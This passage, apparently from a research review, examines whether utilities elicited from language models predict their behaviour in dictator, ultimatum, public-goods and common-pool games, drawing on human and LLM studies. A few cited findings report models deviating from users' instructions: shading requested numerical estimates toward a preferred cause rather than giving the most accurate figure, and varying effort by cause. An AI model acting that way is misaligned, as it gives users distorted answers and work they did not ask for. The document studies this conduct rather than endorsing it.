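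The proposer may instead care about fairness but misjudge how often responders accept low offers. A player that loses 0.25 units of utility for every dollar it is ahead values a 90/10 split at 90 − 0.25 × 80 = 70. If responders accept 10 dollars 60 percent of the time, the low offer has an expected utility of 42, so the player should offer 50. But if the player believes they accept it 90 percent of the time, the expected utility rises to 63, and it makes the low offer.

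Noise can also produce the low offer. If the same fair-minded player has the correct belief, its two options are worth 42 and 50. Under the logit choice rule with a precision of 0.1, it still picks the low offer, the worse option, 31 percent of the time.

Repeating the game would reveal a noisy player, who would usually offer 50. But a hundred more low offers would not distinguish selfishness from the mistaken belief. Economists call this an identification problem, meaning that the data fit several explanations that make different predictions elsewhere. If the experimenter told the selfish player and the fair-minded player the true acceptance rate, only the fair-minded one would switch to 50. The experimenter could also separate them by removing the responder and offering a choice between the 90/10 split and 75 dollars each. The selfish player would take the 90 and the fair-minded one would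 take the 75.

In *Measuring Inequity Aversion in a Heterogeneous Population*, Bellemare, Kröger and van Soest (2008) ran an ultimatum game with members of a Dutch survey panel and asked the 377 proposers how many people out of 100 would accept each possible offer. The proposers' average answers differed substantially from the actual acceptance rates. A statistical model that used these stated beliefs predicted the offers better than one that assumed proposers knew the true rates. Under that assumption, the researchers would have attributed some of the proposers' mistakes about acceptance to their preferences.

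Researchers can sometimes learn about preferences with less information about beliefs. Castillo, Cross and Freer show that in a family of simple bargaining games, a small set of restrictions on preferences and beliefs is enough to test whether a well-behaved preference ordering could have produced the players' moves. A forecaster needs to know more than whether such an ordering exists.

The same problem arises when language models make decisions alone. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied models that diagnose patients. A model that diagnoses an illness it considers 20 percent likely must treat a missed case as at least four times as bad as a false alarm. At 50 percent, the same diagnosis implies only that a missed case is at least as bad. Yamin and colleagues therefore asked for the probability separately from the diagnosis.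 They also asked the models how they weighed the two errors, and all of them struggled to report the weights that best explained their own decisions. Asking a model to describe its utility function is therefore a poor substitute for fitting one to its choices.

### Whether preferred outcomes matter when a model acts

The most basic of the five assumptions is that the model takes outcomes into account when it acts. If it does not, correct beliefs and a good choice rule will not make the prediction reliable.

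In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested it on seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. They first fitted Thurstonian utilities to each model's choices between outcomes, such as saving 60 giant pandas from death, saving 1,000 people of a given nationality from a terminal illness, or adopting a particular policy. The fitted utilities predicted an average of 94.4 percent of held-out choices, and at least 88.9 percent for every model.

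The models then completed four writing tasks: an essay, an abstract for a grant proposal, a report on a technical failure, and a translation from Chinese to English. Each prompt described a competition and named an outcome that a sponsor would fund if the model's piece won. Each test used two prompts that were identical except that one named an outcome from the top third of the model's own ranking and the other named one from the bottom third. Three other language models compared the two pieces without seeing the outcomes. Across 8,400 pairs, the piece written for the preferred outcome won 51.2 percent of the time, excluding ties (95 percent confidence interval 48.7 to 53.6). None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable improvement.

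This result would mean little if the models always wrote as well as they could, or if the judges couldn't tell good writing from bad. Zhou and Ackerman checked by adding a plea for maximum effort to the same prompt. Pieces written with the plea won 76.8 percent of the time, with a reliable improvement in 25 of the 28 combinations. Calling the model "world-class" at the task instead of "skilled" produced a win rate of 61.2 percent. Pieces written for a preferred outcome won only 48.6 percent of comparisons with pieces from the prompt without the plea, so the models could have written better but did not. Neither larger gaps in utility nor letting the models reason before writing made a difference.

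The plea for effort is useful here as a check on the experiment. The 76.8 percent does not show that pleading is a stronger incentive than a preferred outcome, because a plea is an instruction, and developers train these models to follow instructions.

However, when the sponsor would fund something harmful, the models' pieces won only 40.5 percent of comparisons with pieces written for no stated cause, even after Zhou and Ackerman removed outright refusals. The models therefore evidently do take account of what the prize will fund. Zhou and Ackerman chose harmful causes that training had probably taught models to avoid, without using the fitted rankings, but the models would presumably rank such causes near the bottom if asked. Elicited utility may therefore affect effort at the very bottom of the scale, even though it has no visible effect elsewhere.

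Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, found some evidence that preferences affect effort. In an exploratory experiment, they told a model to send a small amount of bitcoin to a named recipient, such as the animal charity The Humane League. The payment tool always returned an error, so they measured persistence by counting the model's attempts before it gave up. In separate conversations, they asked the model to rate how much it would like a 10-dollar donation to each recipient. Ratings correlated with the number of attempts at 0.62 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.50 for GPT-5.5 and 0.42 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

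With only about 15 recipients per model, a correlation has to reach about 0.5 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Claude's result is fairly solid, GPT-5.5's is borderline, and Gemini's could easily be chance. Even for Claude, the ratings account for less than 40 percent of the variation in attempts across recipients.

Preferences had a clearer effect on choices. Betley and colleagues had models rate 100 leisure activities, then asked them to pick at random between two activities for a group of friends. Without tools, the correlation between an activity's rating and how often a model picked it ranged from 0.46 for Claude Opus 4.8 to 0.82 for GPT-5.5 on its highest reasoning setting. The correlation disappeared when the models could call a tool that flipped a coin. The models' ratings also resembled their judgments of what would be good for the user, and those judgments explained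 Claude Opus 4.8's picks better than its own preferences did.

A third experiment looks more like a game, because the model controlled its answer and was told what each answer would bring about. Betley and colleagues asked models to estimate quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user added that a donation would go to a good cause if the estimate was above a certain threshold and to a bad cause if it was below, or the reverse. Most models shifted their estimates towards the side that helped the good cause, even though the user had asked for the most accurate number. But Betley and colleagues inferred the models' values from these same answers, so the experiment did not test an elicited utility.

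Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, measured both choices and performance in the same five models. They used pairwise questions to rank 72 possible donation recipients. The rankings correlated at 0.94 to 0.98 with the models' advice on which of two recipients a user should support, and at 0.80 to 0.91 with their suggestions for dividing $100,000. The models also refused more often to give advice about lower-ranked recipients.

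The models' preferences did not consistently affect their performance. Slama and colleagues told the models that correct answers to reading questions would earn money for a particular recipient. Two models were more accurate for recipients they preferred, by less than one percentage point, one was less accurate for them, and two showed no reliable effect. On harder tasks that required several steps and software tools, preferences had no detectable effect, although the experiment was too small to rule out a modest one.

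The correlations for advice are weaker evidence than they look, because asking which charity a user should support is close to asking which charity the model prefers. Still, together with the results for leisure activities, they suggest that stated preferences predict a model's choices better than the quality of its work. Most moves in economic games are choices. A responder deciding whether to accept 30 dollars chooses directly between two outcomes, and the result doesn't depend on how well it performs a task such as writing an essay.

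Zhou and Ackerman's result is therefore weak evidence that a model will ignore its preferences when it divides money. It is more relevant to games that take effort to play well, such as a long negotiation in which a model has to keep looking for a better deal. Writing quality is also no evidence of what a model expects from its opponent or how far ahead it plans. These experiments do not show whether utilities predict bargaining, because charities do not reject donations and nobody was competing with the model for the money.

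### A test that a utility can fail

In a sound test, the researcher fits the utility and the precision to elicited choices only, and settles any assumptions about beliefs and planning before the first move. The researcher then holds all of these fixed and predicts play in games not used in the fit. If the researcher changes a parameter after seeing the moves, the elicited utility becomes partly inferred from the game, and a close match may reflect the adjustment more than the original preferences.

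Economists have run this kind of test on people. *A Choice Prediction Competition for Social Preferences in Simple Extensive Form Games* describes a contest that used one experiment to build models and another to judge them, with both sets of games drawn at random from the same distribution. Predicting play from a questionnaire is harder because the games differ from the questions in format as well as in payoffs.

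The number of different games matters more than the number of answers. Running one prompt 100 times gives a good estimate of how the model responds to that prompt, but it is still only one test of the utility. Payoffs should vary across games, and each game should appear with its options in different orders to cancel out any position bias.

The predictions also need to be compared with simple baselines. One baseline is a self-interested player who cares only about its own money, and another is a rule that always predicts an equal split. Both can do well without any knowledge of the model's preferences. GPT-4o's even split as a dictator fits the equal-split rule, and its 1-dollar threshold as a responder fits self-interest. A fitted utility would have to get both right to be more useful than these two rules. Mixtures of simple rules are worth including too, because the best baseline in the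 contest for human players assumed that each choice followed one of several rules, such as maximising the joint payoff or increasing fairness.

The hardest baseline to beat is often the model's average move in similar past games. That average includes the effects of the model's habits, its reactions to the wording and its bias towards certain labels. An elicited utility that predicts as accurately without using any moves from a game has done well. Because the average doesn't explain the model's behaviour, it should predict less accurately when the rules or stakes change, so a test should include such changes.

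### Accuracy, log loss and calibration

Accuracy is the share of moves for which the model chose the option with the highest predicted probability. It counts a 51 percent prediction the same as a 99 percent one.

Log loss takes confidence into account. For n moves, it is

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\ln p_t$$

where p is the probability that the prediction gave to the move the model actually made. Lower is better, and a perfect, fully confident forecaster scores 0. Someone who gives each of two options a probability of 50 percent scores 0.69.

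Suppose two options have utilities of 1.0 and 0.6, and the precision is 5. The logit rule gives the better option a probability of 0.88. In the game, the model picks that option 60 percent of the time. The prediction named the right favourite, but its log loss is

$$-(0.6 \ln 0.88 + 0.4 \ln 0.12) \approx 0.93$$

which is worse than the coin flip's 0.69. The prediction loses only 0.13 each time the model picks the favourite, but 2.13 each time it doesn't, and that happens 40 percent of the time.

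With a precision of 1 instead of 5, the same utilities give the better option a probability of 0.60 and reduce the log loss to 0.67. In this example, the questionnaire predicted the preference in the game but not the precision. A researcher can check for this by re-estimating only the precision on a separate set of games and reporting results with both values. The second result no longer relies on elicitation alone, but it shows whether the prediction failed because of the elicited preferences or the precision.

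Predictions are calibrated if events given an 88 percent chance happen about 88 percent of the time. The prediction in the example is badly overconfident. But calibration alone isn't enough. If a model accepts 60 percent of all offers, predicting a 60 percent chance of acceptance for every offer is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish generous offers from stingy ones.

Log loss can also make a comparison unfair. A strictly self-interested baseline assigns zero probability to giving away 50 dollars, so its log loss becomes infinite if GPT-4o does so even once. The simple rules therefore also need noise, set in the same way as for the fitted utility. For offers and bids, the average error in dollars is easier to interpret than log loss and measures level validity directly.

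### How well people's preferences predict their play

It would be unreasonable to demand that a language model's preferences carry over perfectly between games if people's don't. Blanco, Engelmann and Normann (2011), in *A within-subject analysis of other-regarding preferences*, had 72 people play four games for real money, without learning any results until the end. They used a standard model of inequality aversion:

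$$U = x - \alpha \max(y - x, 0) - \beta \max(x - y, 0)$$

Here x is the player's own payoff and y is the other player's. The weight α measures how much the player dislikes being behind, and β measures how much it dislikes being ahead.

The weights came from two of the games. In an ultimatum game over 20 pounds, a responder who finds an offer of 5 pounds only just acceptable has an α of 0.5, because the 5 pounds exactly offset the displeasure of being 10 pounds behind. In a modified dictator game, people chose repeatedly between keeping all 20 pounds and an equal payoff for both players, which ranged from nothing each to 20 pounds each. Someone indifferent between keeping 20 pounds and both players getting 11 has a β of 0.45. The average person switched to the equal payoff at about that point.

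Blanco and colleagues could then predict the other choices. In one game, two players took turns choosing whether to cooperate or defect. If the first player cooperated, the second could cooperate, which gave both players 14 pounds, or defect, which gave the second player 17 and the first 7. For the second player, cooperating has a utility of 14 and defecting has a utility of 17 − 10β, so anyone with a β above 0.3 should cooperate.

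The analysis covered the 61 people whose answers gave a single value for each weight. Inequality aversion predicted the group's overall behaviour quite well, but a person's own weights often revealed little about what that person did in the other games. In one case, the weights helped to predict what individuals did but gave the wrong overall distribution. Earlier research had found that most people are consistent across several versions of the dictator game. Human preferences, like elicited utilities, can therefore predict decisions of the same kind well and decisions of another kind poorly.

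Predictions for whole populations can be more successful. Bellemare and colleagues used the ultimatum game and the proposers' stated beliefs to predict how a separate group of 260 people would divide money as dictators. The predicted distribution was very close to the actual one. This was a real test on another game, but it did not require predicting how much each person would give.

The predicted amounts can still be far from what people do. *Social preferences or moral concerns* (Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2025) started from an earlier experiment in which people chose between two options in several kinds of games. For 96 of these people, it used a utility function that included concern about inequality and about what would happen if everyone acted the same way. The function predicted that dictators would give an average of 16 percent of the money, whereas two earlier studies reported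 28 and 40 percent. It also predicted that responders would, on average, reject offers below 3 percent, while one of those studies reported a threshold of 33 percent.

The comparison figures came from other people in other experiments, and Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe describe the exercise as qualitative. Their predictions did match part of the pattern in an earlier experiment, where both people who gave nothing and people who gave nearly 40 percent rejected some low offers. They suspect that the two-way choices contributed to the low thresholds, since 81 percent of the original participants had accepted even an 85/15 split. Researchers usually elicit utilities from language models with two-way choices as well, so those utilities could have the same problem.

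Predicting the average behaviour of many personas is like predicting the behaviour of a human population, while predicting how much one model will offer is more like predicting what one person will do. The human results suggest that we should expect only modest success at the second task. But Blanco and colleagues had each person play each game only once, so some of the inconsistency they found may be chance variation in single decisions. A researcher can ask a language model to make the same decision hundreds of times, so chance would explain much less of any inconsistency in its play.

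## Predicting play in social dilemmas from elicitation tasks

Abels and colleagues gave language models much the same test that Blanco and colleagues gave people. They fitted utility functions to the choices that three models with public weights (Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B) made in elicitation tasks. They then compared the predictions from those functions with the same models' play in three social dilemmas, which are games that set a player's own interest against the group's. This appears to be the only study that has fitted a language model's utilities outside a strategic game, held them fixed, and used them to predict the model's play.

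### The tasks and the games

The elicitation battery has fifteen tasks and 220 decisions. In six tasks, the model divides tokens between itself and a passive recipient, for example by choosing between two splits. In the other nine, it weighs tokens for itself against a donation to an environmental organisation or the retirement of European emission permits. Ten of the tasks come from earlier research, and Abels and colleagues designed the other five.

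Each game pairs the model with one partner for one to five rounds. In every round, both players receive 10 tokens and choose a whole number from 0 to 10.

In the public goods game, the number is a contribution. If the model contributes x tokens and its partner contributes c, the model earns

$$10 - x + m_{\text{own}}\,x + m_{\text{other}}\,c$$

Both multipliers are below 1, but their sum is greater than 1. With multipliers of 0.6 and 0.8, the model loses 0.4 tokens for each token it contributes, and its partner gains 0.8.

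In the collective-risk dilemma, both players risk losing some or all of the tokens they keep if their combined contributions fall short of a threshold. Suppose each player starts with 10 tokens, the threshold is 10, the partner contributes 5, and falling short brings a 90 percent chance of losing everything. A model that contributes nothing keeps 1 token on average, while one that contributes 5 keeps 5 for certain. If the chance of a loss is only 10 percent, contributing nothing leaves 9 tokens on average, so a self-interested player stops contributing. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) notes that human groups, too, reach the threshold mostly when the risk is high.

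In the common-pool resource dilemma, the number is the effort a player puts into extracting from a shared stock. The stock shrinks with extraction, regrows between rounds, and collapses if it falls too low. Crowding also reduces the return on effort. In one version of the game, the model earns

$$10 + b\,x\,(\bar{z} - x - c)$$

where b is the strength of crowding and z̄ is the total effort at which extraction stops paying. If b is 0.2, z̄ is 18 and the partner's effort is 5, the model earns the most (18.4 tokens) with an effort of 6 or 7, and only 16 with an effort of 10. The partner earns 17 tokens when the model's effort is 6 and 13 when it is 10. A model that holds back may therefore just be looking after its own earnings.

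The players' choices also change an environmental score, which the prompt reports separately from earnings. Contributions to the public good raise this score in some scenarios and lower it in others, which helps distinguish concern for the partner from concern for the environment.

The partner is a script that might contribute the same amount every round, copy the model's last move, or punish a low contribution for one round. The prompt states which rule the script follows, so the researchers don't have to guess what the model expects its partner to do.

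Abels and colleagues created 500 scenarios for each game, varying the number of rounds, the players' starting wealth, the returns and the stakes. Each model played 100 of the scenarios ten times and the other 400 once, under each of 24 personas and a control condition without a persona. The full design has 315,000 plays.

### From priorities to moves

The same utility function covers the tasks and the games:

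$$U = \frac{\theta_m M + \theta_{env} E - \theta_{eq}\,|X-Y|}{10}, \qquad M = (1-\theta_a)X + \theta_a Y$$

X is the model's total earnings, Y is the other player's, M is a weighted average of the two, and E is the environmental score. The material weight θ_m measures how much earnings matter, and altruism, θ_a, is the share of that weight that goes to the other player's earnings. The inequality weight θ_eq penalises a gap in earnings when θ_eq is positive and rewards a gap when it is negative, whoever is ahead. The environmental weight θ_env applies to E. The absolute values of θ_m, θ_eq and θ_env must add up to 1.

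In a single round of the public goods game with multipliers of 0.6 and 0.8, a partner who contributes 5, and no environmental stakes, a model that contributes x earns 14 − 0.4x and its partner earns 8 + 0.8x. If only earnings affect the model's utility, an altruism of 0.5 gives it a utility of 1.1 + 0.02x, so it should contribute everything. An altruism of 0 gives it a utility of 1.4 − 0.04x, so it should contribute nothing. The best contribution switches from nothing to everything when altruism rises above one third.

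To allow for imperfect play, Abels and colleagues use the logit choice rule with an extra term for habit:

$$p(a) \propto e^{\beta q(a) + bR(a)}$$

Here q(a) is the value of move a, β is the precision, and R(a) is 1 if the move repeats the previous one and 0 otherwise. A positive b makes repetition more likely. With no habit and a precision of 20, the player with an altruism of 0.5 contributes all 10 tokens 33 percent of the time and 0 tokens less than 1 percent of the time. The selfish player contributes 0 tokens 55 percent of the time.

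The full rule mixes two kinds of planning and adds lapses, which are moves chosen completely at random:

$$P(a) = (1-\epsilon)\big[(1-\omega)\,p_{\text{full}}(a) + \omega\,p_{\text{one}}(a)\big] + \frac{\epsilon}{11}$$

The lapse rate is ε. A lapse rate of 11 percent lowers the more altruistic player's chance of contributing everything from 33 to 31 percent. With probability ω, the model considers only the current round. Otherwise it plans to the end of the game, with a discount factor δ that can reduce the weight of later rounds.

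The planning terms matter because a short-sighted player can look selfish. Suppose the game lasts two rounds and the partner copies the model's previous move. For each token it contributes in the first round, the model loses 0.4 tokens in that round but gains 0.8 in the second, when the partner copies the contribution. A purely self-interested player that plans ahead therefore contributes everything in the first round if δ is above 0.5, while one that considers only the current round contributes nothing.

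Abels and colleagues estimate the preferences and the other parameters together, using Bayesian priors that favour careful planning and consistent choice. Each elicitation task is a single decision, so for these tasks they fit only the preferences, the precision and the lapse rate.

### Play without a persona

In the control condition, all three models' elicited utilities divided the material weight about equally between the model and the other person. The weight on the partner's earnings inferred from play was close to zero in every game. Other things being equal, a player with the elicited utilities would give up 4 tokens so that someone else could have 5, while one with the utilities inferred from play would keep the 4.

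The environmental weight also fell, from high values for every model in the elicitation tasks to close to zero for all three in the common-pool game and for Muse and Qwen in the public goods game. The inequality weight was close to zero throughout. Because the weights must add up to 1, the drop in environmental weight and the rise in material weight are largely the same finding. The drop in altruism is a separate finding, since altruism only determines how the material weight is divided.

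Abels and colleagues then used the elicited utilities to predict moves in the final round. In all nine combinations of model and game, the models earned more than predicted. The difference was largest in the public goods game for Muse and Qwen, which earned a lot and left their partners with little. The predicted division was more balanced.

Short-sightedness cannot explain an error in the last round, and neither can mistaken beliefs about the partner if the model understood the disclosed rule. The wrong precision is not a good explanation either. A player with an altruism of 0.5 gains utility from every extra token it contributes to the public good, as long as the two players' earnings convert at the same rate and contributions don't harm the environment. It contributes 5 tokens on average if it chooses at random and more as its precision rises, so no level of precision makes it contribute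 close to nothing.

Habit remains a possible explanation, because a model that has contributed little for four rounds may simply do so again in the fifth. Single-round scenarios would rule this out, but Abels and colleagues don't report them separately.

Partners did better in the other two games, although the altruism estimates there were just as low. In both games, a self-interested player often has reason to make choices that also help its partner, so a utility function that greatly overstates a model's altruism can still predict some of its moves correctly. Abels and colleagues compare the outcomes predicted from elicited utilities with the outcomes of actual play, but do not report the predictions' accuracy or log loss on individual moves. The results show the direction of the error, but not whether the elicited utilities predict play better than an assumption of self-interest.

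### Ranks and amounts

A persona describes in words, without numbers, what the model should care about. Under one persona, the model should care only about its own material outcome, while under another it should balance equality against environmental benefit. Abels and colleagues gave 23 of the 24 personas numerical targets for the four preferences. The remaining persona has no targets because it includes no preference that appears in the utility function.

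The fitted preferences correlated strongly with the targets set in the instructions. Pooled across the four preferences, the correlation was 0.92 in the collective-risk dilemma, 0.89 in the public goods game, 0.87 in the common-pool game, and 0.83 in the elicitation tasks. The average estimates for particular targets are less impressive.

| Preference | Target | Elicitation estimate | Game estimate |
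|---|---|---|---|
| Altruism | 0 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Altruism | 1 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Material weight | 1/3 | 0.29 | 0.47 |
| Material weight | 1/2 | 0.35 | 0.48 |
| Material weight | 1 | 0.63 | 0.98 |
| Inequality weight | −1 | −0.97 | −0.99 |
| Inequality weight | −1/2 | −0.34 | −0.27 |
| Inequality weight | 1 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Environmental weight | 0 | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| Environmental weight | 1 | 0.95 | 0.76 |

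Extreme material weights are easy to tell apart, but the games barely distinguish a weight of one third from one half. Many of the targets are extreme, which helps produce a high correlation even when the estimates in between are poor.

These correlations compare each set of estimates with the instructions, so they don't directly show whether elicitation predicts play. Abels and colleagues tested this by correlating the elicited estimates with the game-inferred ones across personas. The correlation was strong for inequality in all three models and for altruism in Gemma and Qwen. It was generally weaker for the environmental and material weights, which estimates from another game predicted better.

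Elicitation therefore has considerable rank validity across personas for some preferences, but poor level validity. Personas told to care only about earnings had an average material weight of 0.63 in the elicitation tasks and 0.98 in the games. Their instructions don't mention the environment, so the models may have used their default weight on it, which is much higher in the elicitation tasks than in the games. If so, a persona controls only the preferences it mentions, and the rest keep the gap between elicitation and play found in the control condition.

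Ranking different models is harder than ranking personas, and three models are too few to test whether elicitation can do it. Andric (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?*, had 24 models without personas rate their own altruism on 15 statements and then make 17 forced choices, such as whether a friend should keep 100 dollars or donate it all. Self-ratings and choices had a correlation of 0.36, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.66. The self-ratings averaged 77.5 percent of the maximum, and the models chose the altruistic option 65.6 percent of the time. Andric concludes that models overestimate their altruism, but the 12-point difference means little because a rating on a seven-point scale and a share of choices have no common unit. The weak correlation is more informative, and *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) also found,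 for 25 models and four personality traits, that self-reports often failed to predict how models ranked in behaviour.

Personas that range from completely selfish to completely altruistic differ from one another much more than ordinary models do, so a measure can order these personas correctly and still be too imprecise to show which of two commercial models is more generous.

### Simpler models and other games

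Abels and colleagues tested whether their behavioural model needed so many parts by fitting it to three quarters of a game's scenarios and predicting moves in the rest. It predicted better than a near-perfect planner with the instructed preferences. It also beat, by less, a version that kept the instructed preferences but fitted precision, planning, habit and lapses. The language models' departures from their instructions were therefore regular enough to help predict new moves. A version that fitted the preferences but assumed near-perfect play also predicted worse on most measures, so fitting the preferences and fitting how the models play both improve prediction.

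The fitted preferences may not be the models' real priorities. If the behavioural model leaves out something that affects play, such as a tendency to choose round numbers, the preference weights can partly absorb it and still improve predictions in similar scenarios. None of the four rival versions combined elicited preferences with a precision fitted to the game, so it is unclear how much of the elicited utilities' error would disappear if the noise level were correct.

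In the transfer test, Abels and colleagues took all the parameters fitted to one game and used them unchanged to predict moves in another. They compared these predictions with those of a near-perfect planner given the persona's instructed preferences. The transferred model usually predicted the right move at least as often as the planner. It was modestly less accurate when predicting Qwen's play in the common-pool game and when predicting Muse's play in the public goods game from the common-pool game. Its log loss was lower than the planner's in every case, but partly because the planner's predictions were so confident.

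For all three models and on every measure, the collective-risk dilemma predicted the other two games better than those two games predicted each other. Abels and colleagues suggest that this is because contributing in the collective-risk dilemma is costly, as in the public goods game, and can prevent a collective loss, as restraint can in the common-pool game. Using the common-pool game to predict the public goods game gave the worst results, and there the transferred model predicted outcomes worse than the planner did.

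Other research suggests that the choice of source game matters a great deal. In *Strategy, Not Payoffs* (2026), which covers simple games with a payoff table, the pair of games accounted for 77.1 percent of the variation in how well behaviour carried over from one game to the other, and the language model for only 2.8 percent. In research from MATS, a fellowship programme for AI safety researchers, forecasts of models' behaviour in new scenarios, based on five to ten calibration scenarios, explained an average of 51 percent of the variation. A few observed moves may therefore predict play better than a long questionnaire, although nobody has compared the two on the same games.

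However, some of what transfers between games may be a way of handling this kind of prompt. The three games share a format, a scale from 0 to 10, a scripted partner and a similar description, and the transferred parameters include habits and planning as well as preferences. Successful transfer therefore doesn't show that games reveal preferences and elicitation tasks don't.

### Other explanations for the gap

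Wording that encourages a model to pursue its own payoff could make it look selfish in a game. Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2025), in *What Do LLMs Want?*, found that hiding the social context of a decision moved models towards maximising their payoffs. Abels and colleagues described the choice as a community contribution, which should have encouraged generosity if it had any effect. But their prompts also state the partner's exact rule and report the model's earnings after every round. A model could easily treat this game as an optimisation problem with one correct answer, and it has less reason to treat a simple choice between two splits that way.

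The wording of the common-pool game may have caused a different problem. It describes extraction as effort on a community resource, which sounds helpful. Personas told to care only about the environment had an average environmental weight of 0.42 in this game, compared with 0.88 in the public goods game and 0.99 in the collective-risk dilemma. Some may have treated more effort as better for the resource, even though the prompt gave the numerical rule for the environmental score.

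Each game had only one description and each persona only one wording. In *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models*, Dong, Kunievsky and Evans (2026) tested how much wording matters by writing 40 versions of each of seven economic tasks, all with the same payoffs. They fitted one simple regression to a model's choices under some wordings and another to its choices under a new wording, then compared the two on the new wording. On a scale from 0 (the same pattern of predictions and choices) to 1 (patterns with nothing in common), the average difference was 0.05 for lotteries, 0.46 for the public goods game, 0.48 for the ultimatum game and 0.53 for the dictator game.

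This scale measures the worst case, so a high value doesn't necessarily mean large errors. When Dong and colleagues added the prompt's wording as a variable in their regression, it explained only 3 percentage points more of the variation in choices if the language model reasoned first, and 8 points more if it didn't. They also used mostly small and older models. Still, wording affects measurements of sharing much more than measurements of risk, and Abels and colleagues found their clearest gap in altruism.

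The evidence from other dilemmas is mixed. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) found that how strongly a suggested default affected choices in two dilemmas depended more on its wording than on the model. But *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (Saponara, Abels and colleagues, 2026) found that the model mattered more than the type of prompt in the centipede game, in which players take turns choosing whether to end the game or pass.

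The elicitation tasks and the games also differ in what the model's tokens do and who receives them. A token given to the environment supports an organisation or retires a permit in the tasks, but only changes a count of "experimental units" in the games. The other party is a person who passively receives tokens in the tasks, but a fully disclosed script in the games. A model might care about people and forests and still see no reason to give up tokens for a script or an abstract score. Its elicited preferences could then be genuine and still fail to predict its play.

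Reasoning effort may also play a part. Abels and colleagues set it to low for the elicitation tasks but mention no setting for the games. If the models reasoned more in the games, they could have contributed less, since *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) found that reasoning models tend to free-ride in public goods games.

Each elicitation task and each play of a game also began in a new conversation. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) found that models' self-reports predicted their behaviour best when both came from the same conversation. Using separate conversations eliminated the link for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) but hardly affected it for honesty. Separate conversations are the right test for most practical purposes, because a company that measures a model's preferences will use the results to predict its behaviour in later conversations.

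Finally, the estimates depend on the behavioural model. Low contributions can come from low altruism, a short planning horizon or heavy discounting, and Abels and colleagues acknowledge that fitting these together doesn't guarantee a unique answer. This is a serious problem for interpreting the exact weights in longer games, but it matters less for the control result, because the final-round comparison shows the same selfish pattern without any planning parameters.

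The elicitation tasks still fail to predict play in the games, but these objections make the cause uncertain. Running both with the same recipients, the same reasoning setting and several wordings would show how much of the gap comes from the games being strategic.

### Bargaining and auctions

Abels and colleagues tested no bargaining games or auctions. One of the main difficulties in both is predicting what the other side will do, and the disclosed scripts remove it. Models may also behave differently with model partners than with scripted ones. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) found that, in groups made up only of language models, ten of eleven models did not show the steep fall in contributions typical of people in repeated public goods games.

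Researchers can elicit beliefs as well as preferences. Yan, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games*, did this for the trust game, in which one player sends money to another, the amount triples, and the receiver decides how much to return. They showed a model five past exchanges and asked what fraction the next receiver would return. They used the answer to generate five new exchanges, asked again, and repeated this 30 times, so that the answers came to reflect the model's own expectations rather than the starting examples.

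Yan and colleagues then held this distribution of expectations fixed and used it to predict how much GPT-4.1 would return as the receiver after it was shown one past exchange. The predictions correlated with its actual returns at 0.82. The correlation was still 0.79 when they assumed that every fraction was equally likely beforehand, so most of the success came from the past exchange. The elicited expectations did reduce the typical error from 0.161 to 0.119 of the money received, but expectations taken from human data did almost as well, at 0.127. This is modest evidence that an elicited belief can help predict play, but the method uses the model's elicited expectations about what others will give to predict what it gives, without any utility function.

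A bargaining test would need to measure both beliefs and preferences. The human data that Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe used suggest a possible design. The 136 participants made choices in 18 games, including six small ultimatum games, and also reported what they expected others to do.

The control estimates show why the type of game would matter. When a dictator divides a fixed 100 dollars, a player with an altruism of exactly 0.5 and no concern for inequality is indifferent between all splits. At 0.45 it should keep everything, and at 0.55 it should give everything away, so an estimate of "about half" cannot predict the gift. As an ultimatum responder, the same player should accept every offer, because rejection destroys money that it values whoever gets it. A purely selfish player should also accept every positive offer. Elicited and game-inferred utilities could therefore differ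 greatly in altruism and still both correctly predict that a responder accepts any positive offer.

Altruism found in elicitation tasks could affect bidding even in an auction with assigned values, if it carried over to play. Suppose a model values an item at 60 dollars in a second-price auction, and its only rival values the item at 50 and bids that amount. The model gains 10 dollars if it wins, but if it bids 0, the rival gets the item for free and gains 50. Leaving the seller aside, a player that cares equally about both bidders should bid 0, while a selfish one should bid 60.

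## Dictator and ultimatum games

Elicited altruism did not carry over to the social dilemmas, where a model also had to consider its partner's moves and later rounds. Dictator and ultimatum games, in which players divide a fixed sum, remove most of those complications. Researchers usually fit a utility function to the division, so the resulting utilities are game-inferred. Their predictive validity depends on whether they also predict the same model's choices when the wording, the role or the game changes.

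### What the two weights predict

The usual utility function for this purpose is the model of inequality aversion that Blanco and colleagues tested on people. The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed it in 1999:

$$U = x - \alpha \max(y - x, 0) - \beta \max(x - y, 0)$$

As before, x is the player's own payoff, y is the other player's, α is the weight on being behind, and β is the weight on being ahead. Some papers call α envy and β guilt.

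Suppose a dictator gives away a share p of the money, up to half. It keeps 1 − p and ends up ahead by 1 − 2p, so

$$U(p) = 1 - p - \beta(1 - 2p) = (1 - \beta) + (2\beta - 1)p$$

If β is above 0.5, the dictator gives half, because utility rises with every dollar given up to that point; if β is below 0.5, the dictator gives nothing. Giving more than half would lose money and also leave the dictator behind the recipient, so no dictator with positive weights does it.

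A responder who accepts a share s below half falls behind by 1 − 2s. Accepting is worth s − α(1 − 2s), and rejecting is worth zero. The responder therefore accepts if

$$s \ge \frac{\alpha}{1 + 2\alpha}$$

The threshold is 25 percent when α is 0.5 and 33 percent when α is 1. It never reaches half, however large α becomes.

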